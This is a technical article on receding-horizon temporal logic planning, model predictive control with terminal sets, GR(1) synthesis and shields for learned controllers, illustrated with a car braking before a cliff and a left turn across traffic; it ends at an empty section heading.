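# Receding-horizon temporal logic planning and the shielding of learned controllers

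## Safety over an endless run and the limits of looking ahead

Receding-horizon temporal logic planning and shielding are two methods for making a machine that runs indefinitely meet a formally stated requirement. The planning method, which belongs to control engineering, solves a short planning problem, carries out the beginning of the plan and then solves the next short problem, so that the chain of plans meets the requirement over the whole run. Shielding grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. It adds a component, the shield, to a trained controller that has no guarantee of its own. The shield blocks an action only if safety could no longer be guaranteed after it.

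Both methods must meet a requirement that covers infinitely many steps, but a computer can examine only some of them before it has to act. An action may pass every check over the next few steps and still make a later accident unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a car heading for a cliff. The controller has to slow the car long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. A simplified version of this example, with distances and speeds in whole numbers, is enough to introduce the concepts that both methods use.

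### The braking car in temporal logic

The car's state is $(d, v)$, where $d$ is its distance from the edge in cells and $v$ is its speed towards the edge, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the controller changes the speed by $a$, which is $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, keeping the speed within that range, and the car then moves forward at the new speed. So $v' = v + a$ and $d' = d - v'$. From $(6, 2)$, braking leads to $(5, 1)$, holding the speed leads to $(4, 2)$, and accelerating leads to $(3, 3)$. The car is safe as long as $d$ is at least 1.

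Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about infinite runs, such as the sequence of states this car passes through. Its building blocks are propositions that are true or false in a single state, such as $d \ge 1$. The operators "and", "or" and "not" combine them, and four others refer to later steps.

| Operator | Written | Holds at step $i$ if | On the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | $X\,p$ | $p$ holds at step $i+1$ | $X(v=0)$: one step later the car is at rest |
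| always | $G\,p$ | $p$ holds at step $i$ and at every later step | $G(d \ge 1)$: the car never goes over the edge |
| eventually | $F\,p$ | $p$ holds at step $i$ or at some later step | $F(v=0)$: the car comes to rest at some time |
| until | $p\,U\,q$ | $q$ holds at some step $j \ge i$, and $p$ at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ | $(v \le 1)\,U\,\textit{open}$: the car creeps until a gate opens |

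A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step. Most of the language's power comes from nesting operators. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the example $G(r \lor X g)$ from the inside out. Here $r$ concerns the present step, $X g$ concerns the next one, and the outer $G$ requires that, at every step of the run, $r$ holds now or $g$ holds next. The same language can describe the car's mechanics. For example, $G(v = 3 \rightarrow X(v \ge 2))$ means that one step of braking slows the car from its top speed by at most one unit.

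### Safety properties and progress properties

The car's requirement, $G(d \ge 1)$, is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definition still in use. A property is a set $P$ of infinite runs, and it is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ has some finite beginning $\sigma_i$ such that $\sigma_i\beta$ lies outside $P$ for every infinite continuation $\beta$. This means that a violation occurs at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. For the car, that point is the first step with $d \le 0$.

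Other requirements have no such point. $G F (v = 0)$ requires that at every step the car is at rest or will be later, so it must stop again and again. A car that has driven for a million steps without stopping has not violated this, because it may stop on the next step. Requirements that something happen again and again are progress properties. They belong to a wider class that Alpern and Schneider call liveness, in which every finite sequence $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta$ in $P$. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) notes that a finite observation can always refute a violated safety property but can never refute a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns the stopping requirement into a safety property. For example, ten steps in a row without a stop violate "at rest at least once in every ten steps".

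Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ contain every run except those in $\bar P$ but outside $P$. Then $\bar P \cap L = P$, and a short topological argument shows that $L$ is a liveness property. For the creeping car in the table, the safety part forbids a speed above 1 before the gate opens, and the liveness part requires the gate to open eventually.

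Safety and liveness need different proofs. A proof of safety rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that the controller can keep true at every later step. A proof of liveness needs a quantity that decreases towards the goal and cannot decrease forever. The car must satisfy $d \ge 1$, but this condition is not an invariant. It holds in the state $(1, 2)$, but even the hardest braking leads from there to $(0, 1)$, where it fails. Proving the car safe therefore requires a stronger condition that braking can preserve.

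Requirements can also conflict. Some runs satisfy $G(d \ge 1)$, and some satisfy the progress property $G F(v \ge 1)$, which requires the car to move infinitely often. No run satisfies both, because every move uses up at least one cell of a finite road. A specification is realizable if some controller can meet it under every environment behaviour that the assumptions allow, so the two properties together are not realizable from any state.

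### Automata and abstractions

A program usually handles a safety property by turning its formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step. In the version that Alshiekh and colleagues use, some states are safe, and a run satisfies the property if and only if the automaton never leaves them. For $G(d \ge 1)$, one safe state and one error state suffice. If there is also a rule that a car may not accelerate for two steps after braking, the automaton needs three safe states to record whether two, one or no forbidden steps remain. Accelerating during the ban leads to the error state.

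In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) proved that automata that reject a run only by reaching an undefined transition after finitely many steps correspond exactly to safety properties. They start from a deterministic automaton that accepts a run if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often. They then delete every state from which no accepting state is reachable and make the remaining states accepting. The new automaton rejects only through undefined transitions, and if the original property was a safety property, it accepts exactly the same runs as the original automaton.

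An automaton of this kind detects violations. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) includes a theorem that such detection is possible for every safety property. If some run violates the property, then there is a finite beginning after which every continuation violates it. For a car at a cliff, detection comes too late. In the state $(3, 3)$ the automaton for $G(d \ge 1)$ is still in its safe state, because the formula alone allows a next state such as $(3, 0)$. Ruling out that continuation requires knowing how cars brake.

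That knowledge comes from an abstraction, a finite model that covers every behaviour of the real system relevant to the specification. Suppose the real car has a continuous position, $d$ counts the whole cells left before the edge, and the drive is imprecise, so a nominal speed of 2 carries the car between 2 and 2.5 cells. After rounding, $d$ may fall by 2 or by 3, and the abstraction has to list both outcomes. The same holds for speeds 1 and 3, while a parked car stays where it is. The guarantee is false if the abstraction omits an outcome that does occur, whereas listing one that never occurs only restricts the car's movement more than necessary.

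The choice of state is also a modelling decision. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study a car on a discretised road between two walls and record only its position. Speed is then the difference between two successive positions, acceleration the difference between two successive speeds, and so on. A limit on a difference of order $k$ therefore involves $k+1$ consecutive positions. Their synthesis algorithm stores the last $k$ positions and combines them with each possible next position, and they prove that no shorter memory suffices in general. In their example, positions near a wall are safe in themselves, but a car with limited braking that enters them at high speed can no longer avoid a crash. The state of the car at the cliff already includes its speed, which serves the same purpose as storing past positions.

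### The game against the environment

When an action can have several outcomes, planning ahead becomes a game. The controller picks an action, the environment picks one of the outcomes that the abstraction lists for it, and the controller wins if the run stays safe forever. The environment has no aims, but treating it as an opponent means that the controller must cope with every listed outcome. The controller moves first here, as it does in the work of Cano and colleagues, while the environment moves first in the games of Alshiekh and colleagues. The precise car, which always moves exactly $v'$ cells, is the special case in which the environment has a single move.

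The winning region is the set of states from which some strategy stays safe forever, whatever the environment does. For the precise car a short calculation finds it. Nothing saves more distance than braking at every step. A car at speed $v$ that does so moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to 0, which adds up to $v(v-1)/2$. The car can therefore stay safe forever exactly if

$$d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2} \ge 1.$$

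One cell is enough at speeds 0 and 1, but speed 2 needs two cells and speed 3 needs four. The inequality is also the stronger condition that the safety proof was missing, because it is an invariant. Braking at speed $v \ge 1$ lowers both $d$ and the braking distance by $v-1$, so the left-hand side stays constant. When the car is parked, neither changes.

Most systems have no such formula, and a program computes the region by elimination. Let $W_0$ be the set of all states that satisfy the requirement at this moment, and let

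$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } W_i \text{ under every environment move} \,\}.$$

In the car example, the first round removes $(1,2)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,3)$, because even the hardest braking from these states leads to $d \le 0 $ in one step. The second round removes $(3,3)$, because braking from there leads to $(1,2)$. The third round removes nothing, leaving the set given by the inequality. The elimination always stops when there are finitely many states. Every remaining state has an action that keeps the run within the remaining set, so the controller can keep the run safe forever. From any state removed in round $i$, the environment can force a violation within $i$ steps.

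*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the same computation starting from the losing states. It collects these states, which it calls the attractor of the bad states, and takes the complement to get the winning states. The winning strategy is to move only to winning states. According to *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020), solving a safety game takes time $O(|V| + |E|)$, linear in the number of states and transitions. A strategy that permits every action guaranteed to stay in the winning region is maximally permissive, which Cano and colleagues define to mean that its runs include those of every other winning strategy. A shield applies this strategy to the actions a learned controller proposes.

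The imprecise car shows how rounding can make a model too cautious. If every moving step may take one extra cell, braking from speed 3 may use up three cells and then two, so the car needs six cells where the precise car needed four. At speed 2 it needs three. Braking from speed 3 carries the real vehicle at most 2.5 and then 1.5 cells, four in all, so five whole cells would leave it with one to spare. Because the abstraction rounds up at every step, it counts the state $(5,3)$ as losing, although no real car that brakes there would go over the edge. If the environment could also push a parked car by a cell, every state would be losing. Cano and colleagues exclude this in their example by assuming that the largest disturbance is smaller than the largest displacement the controller can choose.

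### Probabilities in place of an opponent

Learned controllers are usually trained in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition. A policy picks an action in each state. Its return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return, without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

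A high expected return does not guarantee safety. Suppose the cell model is accurate and an extra cell occurs with probability one tenth at each moving step. A car at $(5,3)$ that brakes hard goes over the edge only if both braking steps bring an extra cell, which has probability one in a hundred. If fast driving earns enough reward, a policy that enters this state can be optimal. But small risks accumulate over an endless run, and a car that entered this state a hundred times would go over at least once with probability 63 per cent. The safety game takes no account of probability, so $(5,3)$ is lost because the model allows the car to go over the edge even when it brakes hard.

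### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

When the winning region has not been computed, the obvious substitute is to look a few steps ahead and accept an action if some continuation stays safe for that long. The number of steps is called the horizon.

Suppose the precise car is at $(6,2)$ and its planner favors speed. Accelerating leads to $(3,3)$. A planner with a two-step horizon accepts this action because braking next leads to $(1,2)$, which still satisfies $d \ge 1$. From $(3,3)$, the planner again needs two safe steps, but braking gives $d = 1$ and then $d = 0$, and every other choice is worse. No safe plan exists, so an accident is certain even though the car has not yet broken a constraint. A planner with a three-step horizon would have rejected the acceleration at $(6,2)$ because the third position violates $d \ge 1$ even if the car brakes.

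Lookahead is the elimination of losing states, stopped early. The set $W_i$ contains the states from which the controller can stay safe for $i$ more steps, so a planner with horizon $N$ accepts an action exactly if it leads into $W_{N-1}$. For this car the elimination finishes after two rounds, so a horizon of three steps is enough. By the same reasoning, a car with top speed $V$ needs a horizon of $V$ steps. A car that can reach 30 cells per step has a braking distance of 435 cells and needs a horizon of 30. Every finite model has a sufficient horizon, but choosing it requires knowing how many rounds the elimination takes, and the direct way to find out is to solve the game.

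### Receding-horizon control

Control engineers have long planned with short horizons, because a plan over a few steps is a problem that a solver can finish in time. The procedure is receding-horizon control, better known as model predictive control. At each step the controller observes the state $x$, computes the best sequence of $N$ inputs, applies only the first of them, observes the new state and plans again. With dynamics $f$, a set $\mathcal X$ of permitted states and a set $\mathcal U$ of permitted inputs, the problem at each step is

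$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) + V_f(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x,\;\; x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathcal X,\;\; u_i \in \mathcal U,\;\; x_N \in \mathcal X_f .$$

The function $\ell$ is the cost of one step, and $V_f$ is a cost on the final state. Frequent replanning corrects for model errors and brings in new observations, but the controller still looks only $N$ steps ahead. Without the last constraint, $x_N \in \mathcal X_f$, it can plan itself into a dead end, as the car did.

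Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, simulated this. His system has a position and a speed, each confined to values between $-10$ and 10, and an acceleration of at most 20 in either direction, with time steps of 0.05. It starts at position 7.3 with speed 10. Full braking takes off one unit of speed per step, so a stop takes ten steps, and the horizon was five. The solver found a plan five times in a row. At the sixth attempt no input sequence respected the limits, and the simulation ended with an error. When Fink added the constraint on the final state, the same start caused no trouble: the controller braked at full strength from the first step and stayed within the limits. The start was at the very edge of what is possible. (Full braking from speed 10 covers 2.75 units, which puts the exact edge at 7.25, so the printed 7.3 is presumably a rounded figure.)

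The terminal set $\mathcal X_f$ contains states known to be safe forever under some simple controller, and a short plan must end in it. For the car, let $\mathcal X_f$ be all states with speed at most 1 and $d \ge 1$. The simple controller brakes, so a car at speed 1 drops to 0 before it moves and keeps its distance. At $(6,2)$ the two-step planner now rejects accelerating, because braking on the next step would only bring the speed down to 2, which is outside the terminal set. The plan to hold the speed and then brake is valid and takes the car through $(4,2)$ to $(3,1)$.

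### Why a solvable problem stays solvable

A terminal set makes a planner recursively feasible, which means that if the planning problem is solvable now, it will also be solvable at the next step. The planner therefore never runs out of valid plans. The proof needs only that the terminal set $\mathcal X_f$ lies within $\mathcal X$ and that, for every $x$ in $\mathcal X_f$, the terminal controller's input $\kappa(x)$ lies in $\mathcal U$ and the next state $f(x, \kappa(x))$ lies in $\mathcal X_f$.

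Suppose the problem at time $t$ has a solution with inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and predicted states $x_0, \dots, x_N$. The controller applies $u_0$, and the system moves to $x_1$. For the new problem, which starts at $x_1$, drop the used input and append the terminal controller at the end:

$$u_1,\; u_2,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1},\; \kappa(x_N).$$

This sequence leads through $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and then to $f(x_N, \kappa(x_N))$. The old plan kept $x_1, \dots, x_N$ within $\mathcal X$. Since $x_N$ is in the terminal set, the appended input is permitted and the new final state is also in the terminal set. So the new problem is solvable. By induction, if the first problem is solvable, then all later ones are. Since each state the system actually visits is the start of a solvable problem, the run never leaves $\mathcal X$.

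The shifted plan serves only to prove that a feasible plan exists. The solver can find a better one and normally does. The argument holds however short the horizon is and whatever the dynamics are, which is why it recurs throughout the field. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) shifts the old inputs and appends the terminal controller for a system built on measured data. *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the argument to systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, using a feedback law to extend the old solution from its end point.

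The proof assumes that the system actually moves to $x_1$, and it can fail when the system doesn't. For example, the imprecise car at $(4,2)$ might plan to "hold, then brake", which should take it to $(1,1)$. If the first move takes it an extra cell, it reaches $(1,2)$, and the rest of the plan carries it over the edge. *Data-driven distributionally robust MPC for constrained stochastic systems* (2021) repairs the proof with two changes. First, the terminal controller must keep the system in the terminal set under every possible disturbance. Second, the planner chooses a policy that specifies what to do after each disturbance, instead of a fixed list of inputs. After the first disturbance, the rest of the policy serves as the shifted plan. With these changes, the planner rejects holding the imprecise car's speed at $(4,2)$ and accepts braking.

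Recursive feasibility also does not guarantee progress. A car that parks at $d = 20$ and never moves again still solves every planning problem. For the task of steering a system to a target, Fink obtains progress from the final cost $V_f$. He chooses $V_f$ so that the shifted plan's cost is no higher than the old plan's, which ensures that the optimal cost never rises from one step to the next. This is the other kind of proof that Alpern and Schneider describe, with the cost as the decreasing quantity.

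### Too short or too cautious

The terminal set also rules out some safe accelerations. A car at $(20,2)$ has 20 free cells ahead. Accelerating would take it to $(17,3)$, where four free cells would be enough to stay safe. But a two-step plan that begins by accelerating ends at speed 2 or more, outside the terminal set, so the planner rejects it, and would do so even with a thousand free cells ahead. A car that starts at speed 2 or less therefore never reaches speed 3 under this planner. The following table shows which planners let the precise car accelerate at speed 2.

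| Planner | $d=6$ | $d=7$ | $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no terminal set | yes | yes | yes |
| Two steps, terminal set $v \le 1$ | no | no | no |
| Three steps, with or without the terminal set | no | yes | yes |
| Correct answer from the winning region | no | yes | yes |

A short horizon can be unsafe without a terminal set and too cautious with one. Without a terminal set, the planner accepts actions that lead into $W_{N-1}$, which contains the winning region and shrinks towards it as the horizon grows. With a terminal set, it accepts actions that lead to states from which the terminal set can be reached in $N-1$ safe steps. These states form a subset of the winning region that grows with the horizon. For this car, both sets first equal the winning region at a horizon of three steps, but this need not happen in other systems. For example, a train on a closed loop without sidings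 can run safely forever, but if the terminal set contains only states in which the train is parked in a siding, no horizon is long enough to find a plan.

A larger terminal set makes planning less cautious. Fink points out that a small one also shrinks the set of states from which a plan exists. If the car had to end its two-step plan at speed 0, it would have no plan from speed 3, however far it was from the edge. The terminal set can instead be the largest set that some controller can keep invariant, which for the car is the winning region. A plan then exists from exactly the states in the terminal set, whatever the horizon, so looking one step ahead always gives the correct answer.

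This moves all the work into computing the region beforehand, which takes longer for larger models. On a road of 1,000 cells, the car has 4,000 states with $d \ge 1$. Adding a second car with its own position and speed raises the number to 16 million, and each further car multiplies it by another 4,000. Solving the game takes time linear in the size of the game, which grows exponentially with the number of objects in the model. Receding-horizon temporal logic planning therefore divides the task into short problems linked by an invariant, for specifications in a class of LTL called GR(1).

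## Planning with a chain of short-horizon specifications

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller that meets a specification whatever the environment does. The classical method for general LTL specifications translates the formula into an automaton and then makes that automaton deterministic, and each step can increase its size exponentially. No method can avoid doubly exponential running time on every formula, because deciding whether an LTL specification is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, recall that these results gave synthesis a reputation for being hopelessly intractable and kept many practitioners from trying it. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) still begins its introduction of GR(1) with this doubly exponential complexity.

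*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2010) restricts specifications to GR(1), for which synthesis takes polynomial time, and splits the synthesis problem into short-horizon problems. A solver computes a strategy for each problem, and the machine runs the strategies one after another. Every strategy also keeps a condition $\Phi$ true, which ensures that the next strategy can always start.

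### The GR(1) form

GR(1) is short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A specification of this kind has assumptions about the environment on the left and guarantees by the controller on the right:

$$\Big(\theta_e \wedge G\rho_e \wedge \bigwedge_{k=1}^{m} G F\, J^e_k\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \Big(\theta_s \wedge G\rho_s \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} G F\, J^s_i\Big).$$

The conditions $\theta_e$ and $\theta_s$ constrain the first state, the rules $\rho_e$ and $\rho_s$ are safety properties that relate each state to the next, and the progress properties use conditions $J$ on single states. Bloem and colleagues read the arrow strictly, which means the controller must obey $\rho_s$ for as long as the environment has obeyed $\rho_e$. It may not break a rule now even if the environment will break one later.

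*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) illustrates the form with a left turn across oncoming traffic. An autonomous car passes through cells 7, 8, 4 and 9 in that order, and an oncoming vehicle passes through cells 0 to 6, so their paths cross in cell 4. At each step, the oncoming vehicle stays where it is or advances one cell. The car, knowing that move, then also stays or advances one cell. If $x_a$ is the car's cell and $x_h$ is the oncoming vehicle's, the safety guarantee is $G\,\neg(x_a = 4 \wedge x_h = 4)$ and the progress guarantee is $G F(x_a = 9)$. The car never leaves cell 9, so reaching it once satisfies the progress guarantee.

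Without a progress assumption, this specification is unrealizable. If the oncoming vehicle starts in cell 2 and the car in cell 7, the oncoming vehicle can reach cell 4 in two steps and stay there forever. The assumption $G F(x_h = 6)$ rules this out, and the car can then wait in cell 8 until the oncoming vehicle reaches cell 5 or 6.

Assumptions can also let a controller meet its specification without doing its task, because a GR(1) formula is true whenever its left side is false. Suppose someone adds the reasonable-looking assumption that the oncoming driver never enters an occupied cell. The car can now stop in cell 4 and stay there. The oncoming vehicle then never reaches cell 6, so the progress assumption fails and the car meets its specification without completing the turn. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* lists several lines of research that try to exclude such controllers,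 for example by allowing degrees of cooperation between the two players. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use a simpler restriction in which assumptions may refer only to variables that the environment controls. This excludes the added assumption because it mentions the car's position.

### What the solver computes

The algorithm of Bloem and colleagues builds layers of states around each progress guarantee in turn. For guarantee $i$, the innermost layer contains the states where $J^s_i$ holds and from which the controller can pursue guarantee $i+1$. Each outer layer contains the states from which the controller can force the run into a layer further in. A layer may also include states where the controller can only wait, provided that some $J^e_k$ stays false throughout the wait. If the wait never ends, the environment has broken an assumption and the controller wins. The car waits in this way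 in cell 8 until the oncoming vehicle arrives in cell 6.

The resulting strategy keeps moving to the lowest layer it can reach until $J^s_i$ holds, then turns to guarantee $i+1$. After the last guarantee, it returns to the first. Apart from the state, it stores only which guarantee is next.

For $|V|$ states, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* gives a running time of $nm|V|^3$. Bloem and colleagues also give a cubic bound for a straightforward implementation, but they lower it to $O(nm|V|^2)$ by starting each inner computation from earlier results instead of from scratch. They count symbolic steps, each of which finds the predecessors of a whole set of states at once. Both bounds are polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a road of 20 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, a vehicle's position and the obstacles together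 have $20 \cdot 2^{20}$ combinations, about 21 million.

The algorithm also assumes that $V$ is finite. In *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem extend it to programs that work with integers and real numbers, using a solver for logical formulas over such data. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues instead plan on a finite abstraction of the vehicle.

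### Fitting other requirements into the form

The GR(1) form has no place for a plain "eventually $q$", but one extra variable is enough to express it. Let $z$ be a bit that is false at the start and obeys the rule

$$G\big(X z \leftrightarrow (z \vee q)\big).$$

The bit $z$ becomes true one step after $q$ first holds and then stays true. So $F q$ holds on a run exactly when $G F z$ does, and $G F z$ is an ordinary progress guarantee. The same idea works for a response property $G(q \rightarrow F r)$, in which every request $q$ must eventually get an answer $r$. Here the bit records whether a request is still open, with the rule $X z \leftrightarrow ((z \vee q) \wedge \neg r)$, and the guarantee is that $z$ is false infinitely often. Sometimes the system already stores this information. In a lift controller that Bloem and colleagues specify, a pressed button $b_j$ stays lit until the lift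 is at floor $j$, written $f_j$, so $G F(b_j \rightarrow f_j)$ needs no extra bit.

Stability properties are harder to translate. $F G q$ requires that $q$ holds forever from some step on. The translation adds a bit $z$ that the controller may switch on but never off, with the safety rules $G(z \rightarrow X z)$ and $G(z \rightarrow q)$ and the progress guarantee $G F z$. Every run that meets these conditions satisfies $F G q$, but a controller may be unable to meet them even when $F G q$ is certain to hold. Suppose the environment may light a warning lamp for a single step, at most once, at a time of its choosing, and let $q$ mean that the lamp is off. Every possible run satisfies $F G q$. If the controller switches $z$ on before the lamp has lit, the environment can light it afterwards and break $G(z \rightarrow q)$. If the controller waits for the lamp, it may wait forever and break $G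 F z$. The translated specification is therefore unrealizable. Switching $z$ on commits the controller to $q$ holding from then on, which the environment can prevent, whereas the bit for "eventually" only records what has already happened.

### Sets of states, an order and a map

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues divide the problem by hand, using what the designer knows about the task. For each progress guarantee $J^s_i$ the designer chooses sets of states $W^i_0, W^i_1, \dots, W^i_p$ with these properties:

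- Together the sets cover the whole of $V$. They may overlap.
- Every state in $W^i_0$ satisfies $J^s_i$.
- A partial order $\prec$ ranks the sets, with $W^i_0$ below all the others.

The designer also chooses a map $\mathcal F^i$ that assigns each set its next target. The script letter distinguishes the map from the operator $F$. For every $j \neq 0$, the target must be strictly smaller than the set, $\mathcal F^i(W^i_j) \prec W^i_j$, and $\mathcal F^i(W^i_0)$ is $W^i_0$ itself. The order is partial because a task may offer several routes, and sets on different routes need not be comparable.

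The paper illustrates the idea with ten states, $\nu_1$ to $\nu_{10}$, of which $\nu_{10}$ satisfies the goal. Five sets cover the states and form a chain, $W_0 \prec W_1 \prec W_2 \prec W_3 \prec W_4$, and the map sends each set above $W_0$ to the next one down. The system starts at $\nu_1$, in $W_4$. Full synthesis would compute a strategy from $\nu_1$ to $\nu_{10}$ that handles everything the environment might do along the way. The receding-horizon planner first computes a strategy only from $\nu_1$ into $W_3$. The state the system reaches in $W_3$ may depend on the environment, so the planner waits until the system arrives and then computes a strategy from that state into $W_2$. A third strategy leads into $W_1$ and a fourth to $\nu_{10}$.

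The left turn is just as easy to divide. Let $W_3$, $W_2$, $W_1$ and $W_0$ contain the states with the car in cells 7, 8, 4 and 9, respectively. Getting from cell 7 to cell 8 takes one move, which is always safe. From cell 4 the car can always drive on to cell 9, even if the oncoming vehicle is just entering cell 4, because the car moves second. Only the step from $W_2$ to $W_1$ requires the assumption that the oncoming vehicle will eventually clear the junction.

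### The short-horizon specification

The last ingredient is the condition $\Phi$ on single states. Every permitted initial state must satisfy it. For guarantee $i$ and set $W^i_j$, the short-horizon specification is

$$\Psi^i_j:\quad \Big(\nu \in W^i_j \,\wedge\, \Phi \,\wedge\, G\rho_e \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{k} G F\, J^e_k\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \Big(G\rho_s \,\wedge\, F\big(\nu \in \mathcal F^i(W^i_j)\big) \,\wedge\, G\,\Phi\Big),$$

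where $\nu$ is the current state. It applies to runs that start in $W^i_j$ with $\Phi$ true, in an environment that keeps all the original assumptions. The controller must then obey every original safety rule, reach the next target and keep $\Phi$ true throughout. The recording bit from above turns "eventually" into a progress guarantee, so $\Psi^i_j$ is again a GR(1) specification. It has one progress guarantee where the original had $n$, and its target is closer.

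During operation the planner repeats three steps:

1. It observes the state and picks a set $W^i_j$ that contains it, where $i$ is the guarantee it is currently working on.
2. It runs a strategy for $\Psi^i_j$ until the state lies in a set smaller than $W^i_j$.
3. If that set is $W^i_0$, it turns to the next guarantee, and after the last one to the first. Otherwise it continues with the same guarantee.

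If the state is already in $W^i_0$ when the planner turns to guarantee $i$, there is no smaller set to reach. The planner then takes one step with the strategy for $W^i_0$, which keeps the run safe and $\Phi$ true, and moves on to the next guarantee. In Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' design, a goal generator selects the next short problem and a trajectory planner solves it starting from the observed state.

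### Why the chain meets the whole specification

By Theorem 1 of the method, a controller that switches strategies in this way meets the original specification if every permitted initial state satisfies $\Phi$ and every $\Psi^i_j$ is realizable.

The proof can suppose that the environment assumptions hold, since otherwise the formula's left side is false and the formula holds trivially. Each assumption has the form "always" or "infinitely often", so a run that satisfies it still does after any number of initial steps are removed. The assumptions therefore hold from the point where each strategy starts, whenever that is.

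Safety follows by induction over the switches. At the start $\Phi$ holds, and the state lies in some $W^1_j$ because the sets cover $V$. The starting condition of $\Psi^1_j$ is therefore true, so its strategy satisfies $\rho_s$ at every step and keeps $\Phi$ true in every state. When the planner switches at a state $\nu_t$, the old strategy has kept $\Phi$ true there, and $\nu_t$ again belongs to at least one set for whichever guarantee comes next, so the next strategy's starting condition holds. The same argument applies at each later switch, so the controller always has a valid strategy to run.

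Switching strategies cannot violate a safety rule either. A safety rule in GR(1) relates at most two successive states, so it constrains single transitions. The old strategy chose the transition into $\nu_t$ and the new one chooses the transition out of it, and both obey $\rho_s$. A switch could violate a rule that spans three states, such as the ban on accelerating after braking. The designer first has to turn such a rule into one-step rules by adding the state of its safety automaton to the model, where the new strategy can read it.

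At each step, the vehicle obeys its safety rules because the strategy it is running satisfies them. $\Phi$ may not help the vehicle choose its next safe action, but it guarantees that when the current strategy finishes, another one exists that can take over.

For progress, a strategy running from $W^i_j$ with $j \neq 0$ reaches $\mathcal F^i(W^i_j)$ after finitely many steps under the assumptions, so the state enters a smaller set at that point or sooner, and the planner switches. The sets that the planner picks for guarantee $i$ therefore form a strictly descending sequence. There are only $p+1$ sets, so after at most $p$ switches the sequence arrives at $W^i_0$, where $J^s_i$ holds. The planner then turns to guarantee $i+1$. Each round through the $n$ guarantees takes finitely many steps, so an infinite run contains infinitely many rounds, and every $J^s_i$ holds infinitely often. The proof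 combines the two kinds of argument that Alpern and Schneider require, with $\Phi$ as part of the invariant and the position in the order as the quantity that cannot decrease forever.

The proof depends on the planner switching strategies only when it reaches a set ranked below the one it started from. Ordinary receding-horizon control replans after every input, which could prevent progress here. Suppose two neighbouring sets $A$ and $B$ both rank above $C$, and neither ranks below the other. One valid strategy goes from $A$ through $B$ to $C$, and another goes from $B$ through $A$ to $C$. A planner that picked a new strategy at every step would move between $A$ and $B$ forever, while staying safe and keeping $\Phi$ true. A planner that waits for a lower-ranked set before switching follows the first strategy through $B$ to $C$, though it may pass through sets ranked above its starting set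 on the way.

### Finding $\Phi$ from counterexamples

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues construct $\Phi$ by starting with the weakest candidate, $\Phi = \text{true}$, and testing whether every $\Psi^i_j$ is realizable. Some may not be, because this $\Phi$ allows short problems to start from states in which an accident is already unavoidable. When a specification is unrealizable, the synthesis tool returns starting states from which the environment can win, and they strengthen $\Phi$ to exclude these states. The stronger $\Phi$ also prohibits strategies from entering these states, which may make previously solvable problems unsolvable, so they have to run the test again.

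The precise car at the cliff is a small example of this process. Let its progress property be $G F(v = 0)$, let $W_j$ contain the states with speed $j$, and let the map lower the speed by one. Each short problem ends when the car reaches the next lower speed.

| Round | States that $\Phi$ excludes so far | New counterexamples $(d, v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $(1,2)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,3)$ |
| 2 | $(1,2)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,3)$ | $(3,3)$ |
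| 3 | $(1,2)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,3)$, $(3,3)$ | none |

The elimination of losing states removed the same four states in the same order, so the remaining states form the winning region given by the braking-distance inequality. Here $(3,3)$ passes the first round because its short problem ends at $(1,2)$, which $\Phi$ does not yet exclude.

Each problem can stop at its target because the proof of Theorem 1 uses a strategy only up to the next switch. If all the truncated problems are solvable with the same $\Phi$, running their strategies one after another keeps the run safe for all time, as the full $\Psi^i_j$ require. A solver that enforced safety forever within each problem would find all four bad states in the first round, but it would have to track the car's motion until it stopped.

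The process must end because there are finitely many states, but if $\Phi$ comes to exclude a permitted initial state, the chosen sets and map do not work. The designer can then choose others or, with good grounds, strengthen the environment assumptions. Excluding counterexamples one by one is also impractical on a large model, so the designer has to recognise the pattern behind them and write it as a formula, as one would replace the four states in the table with the inequality.

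### What the division saves

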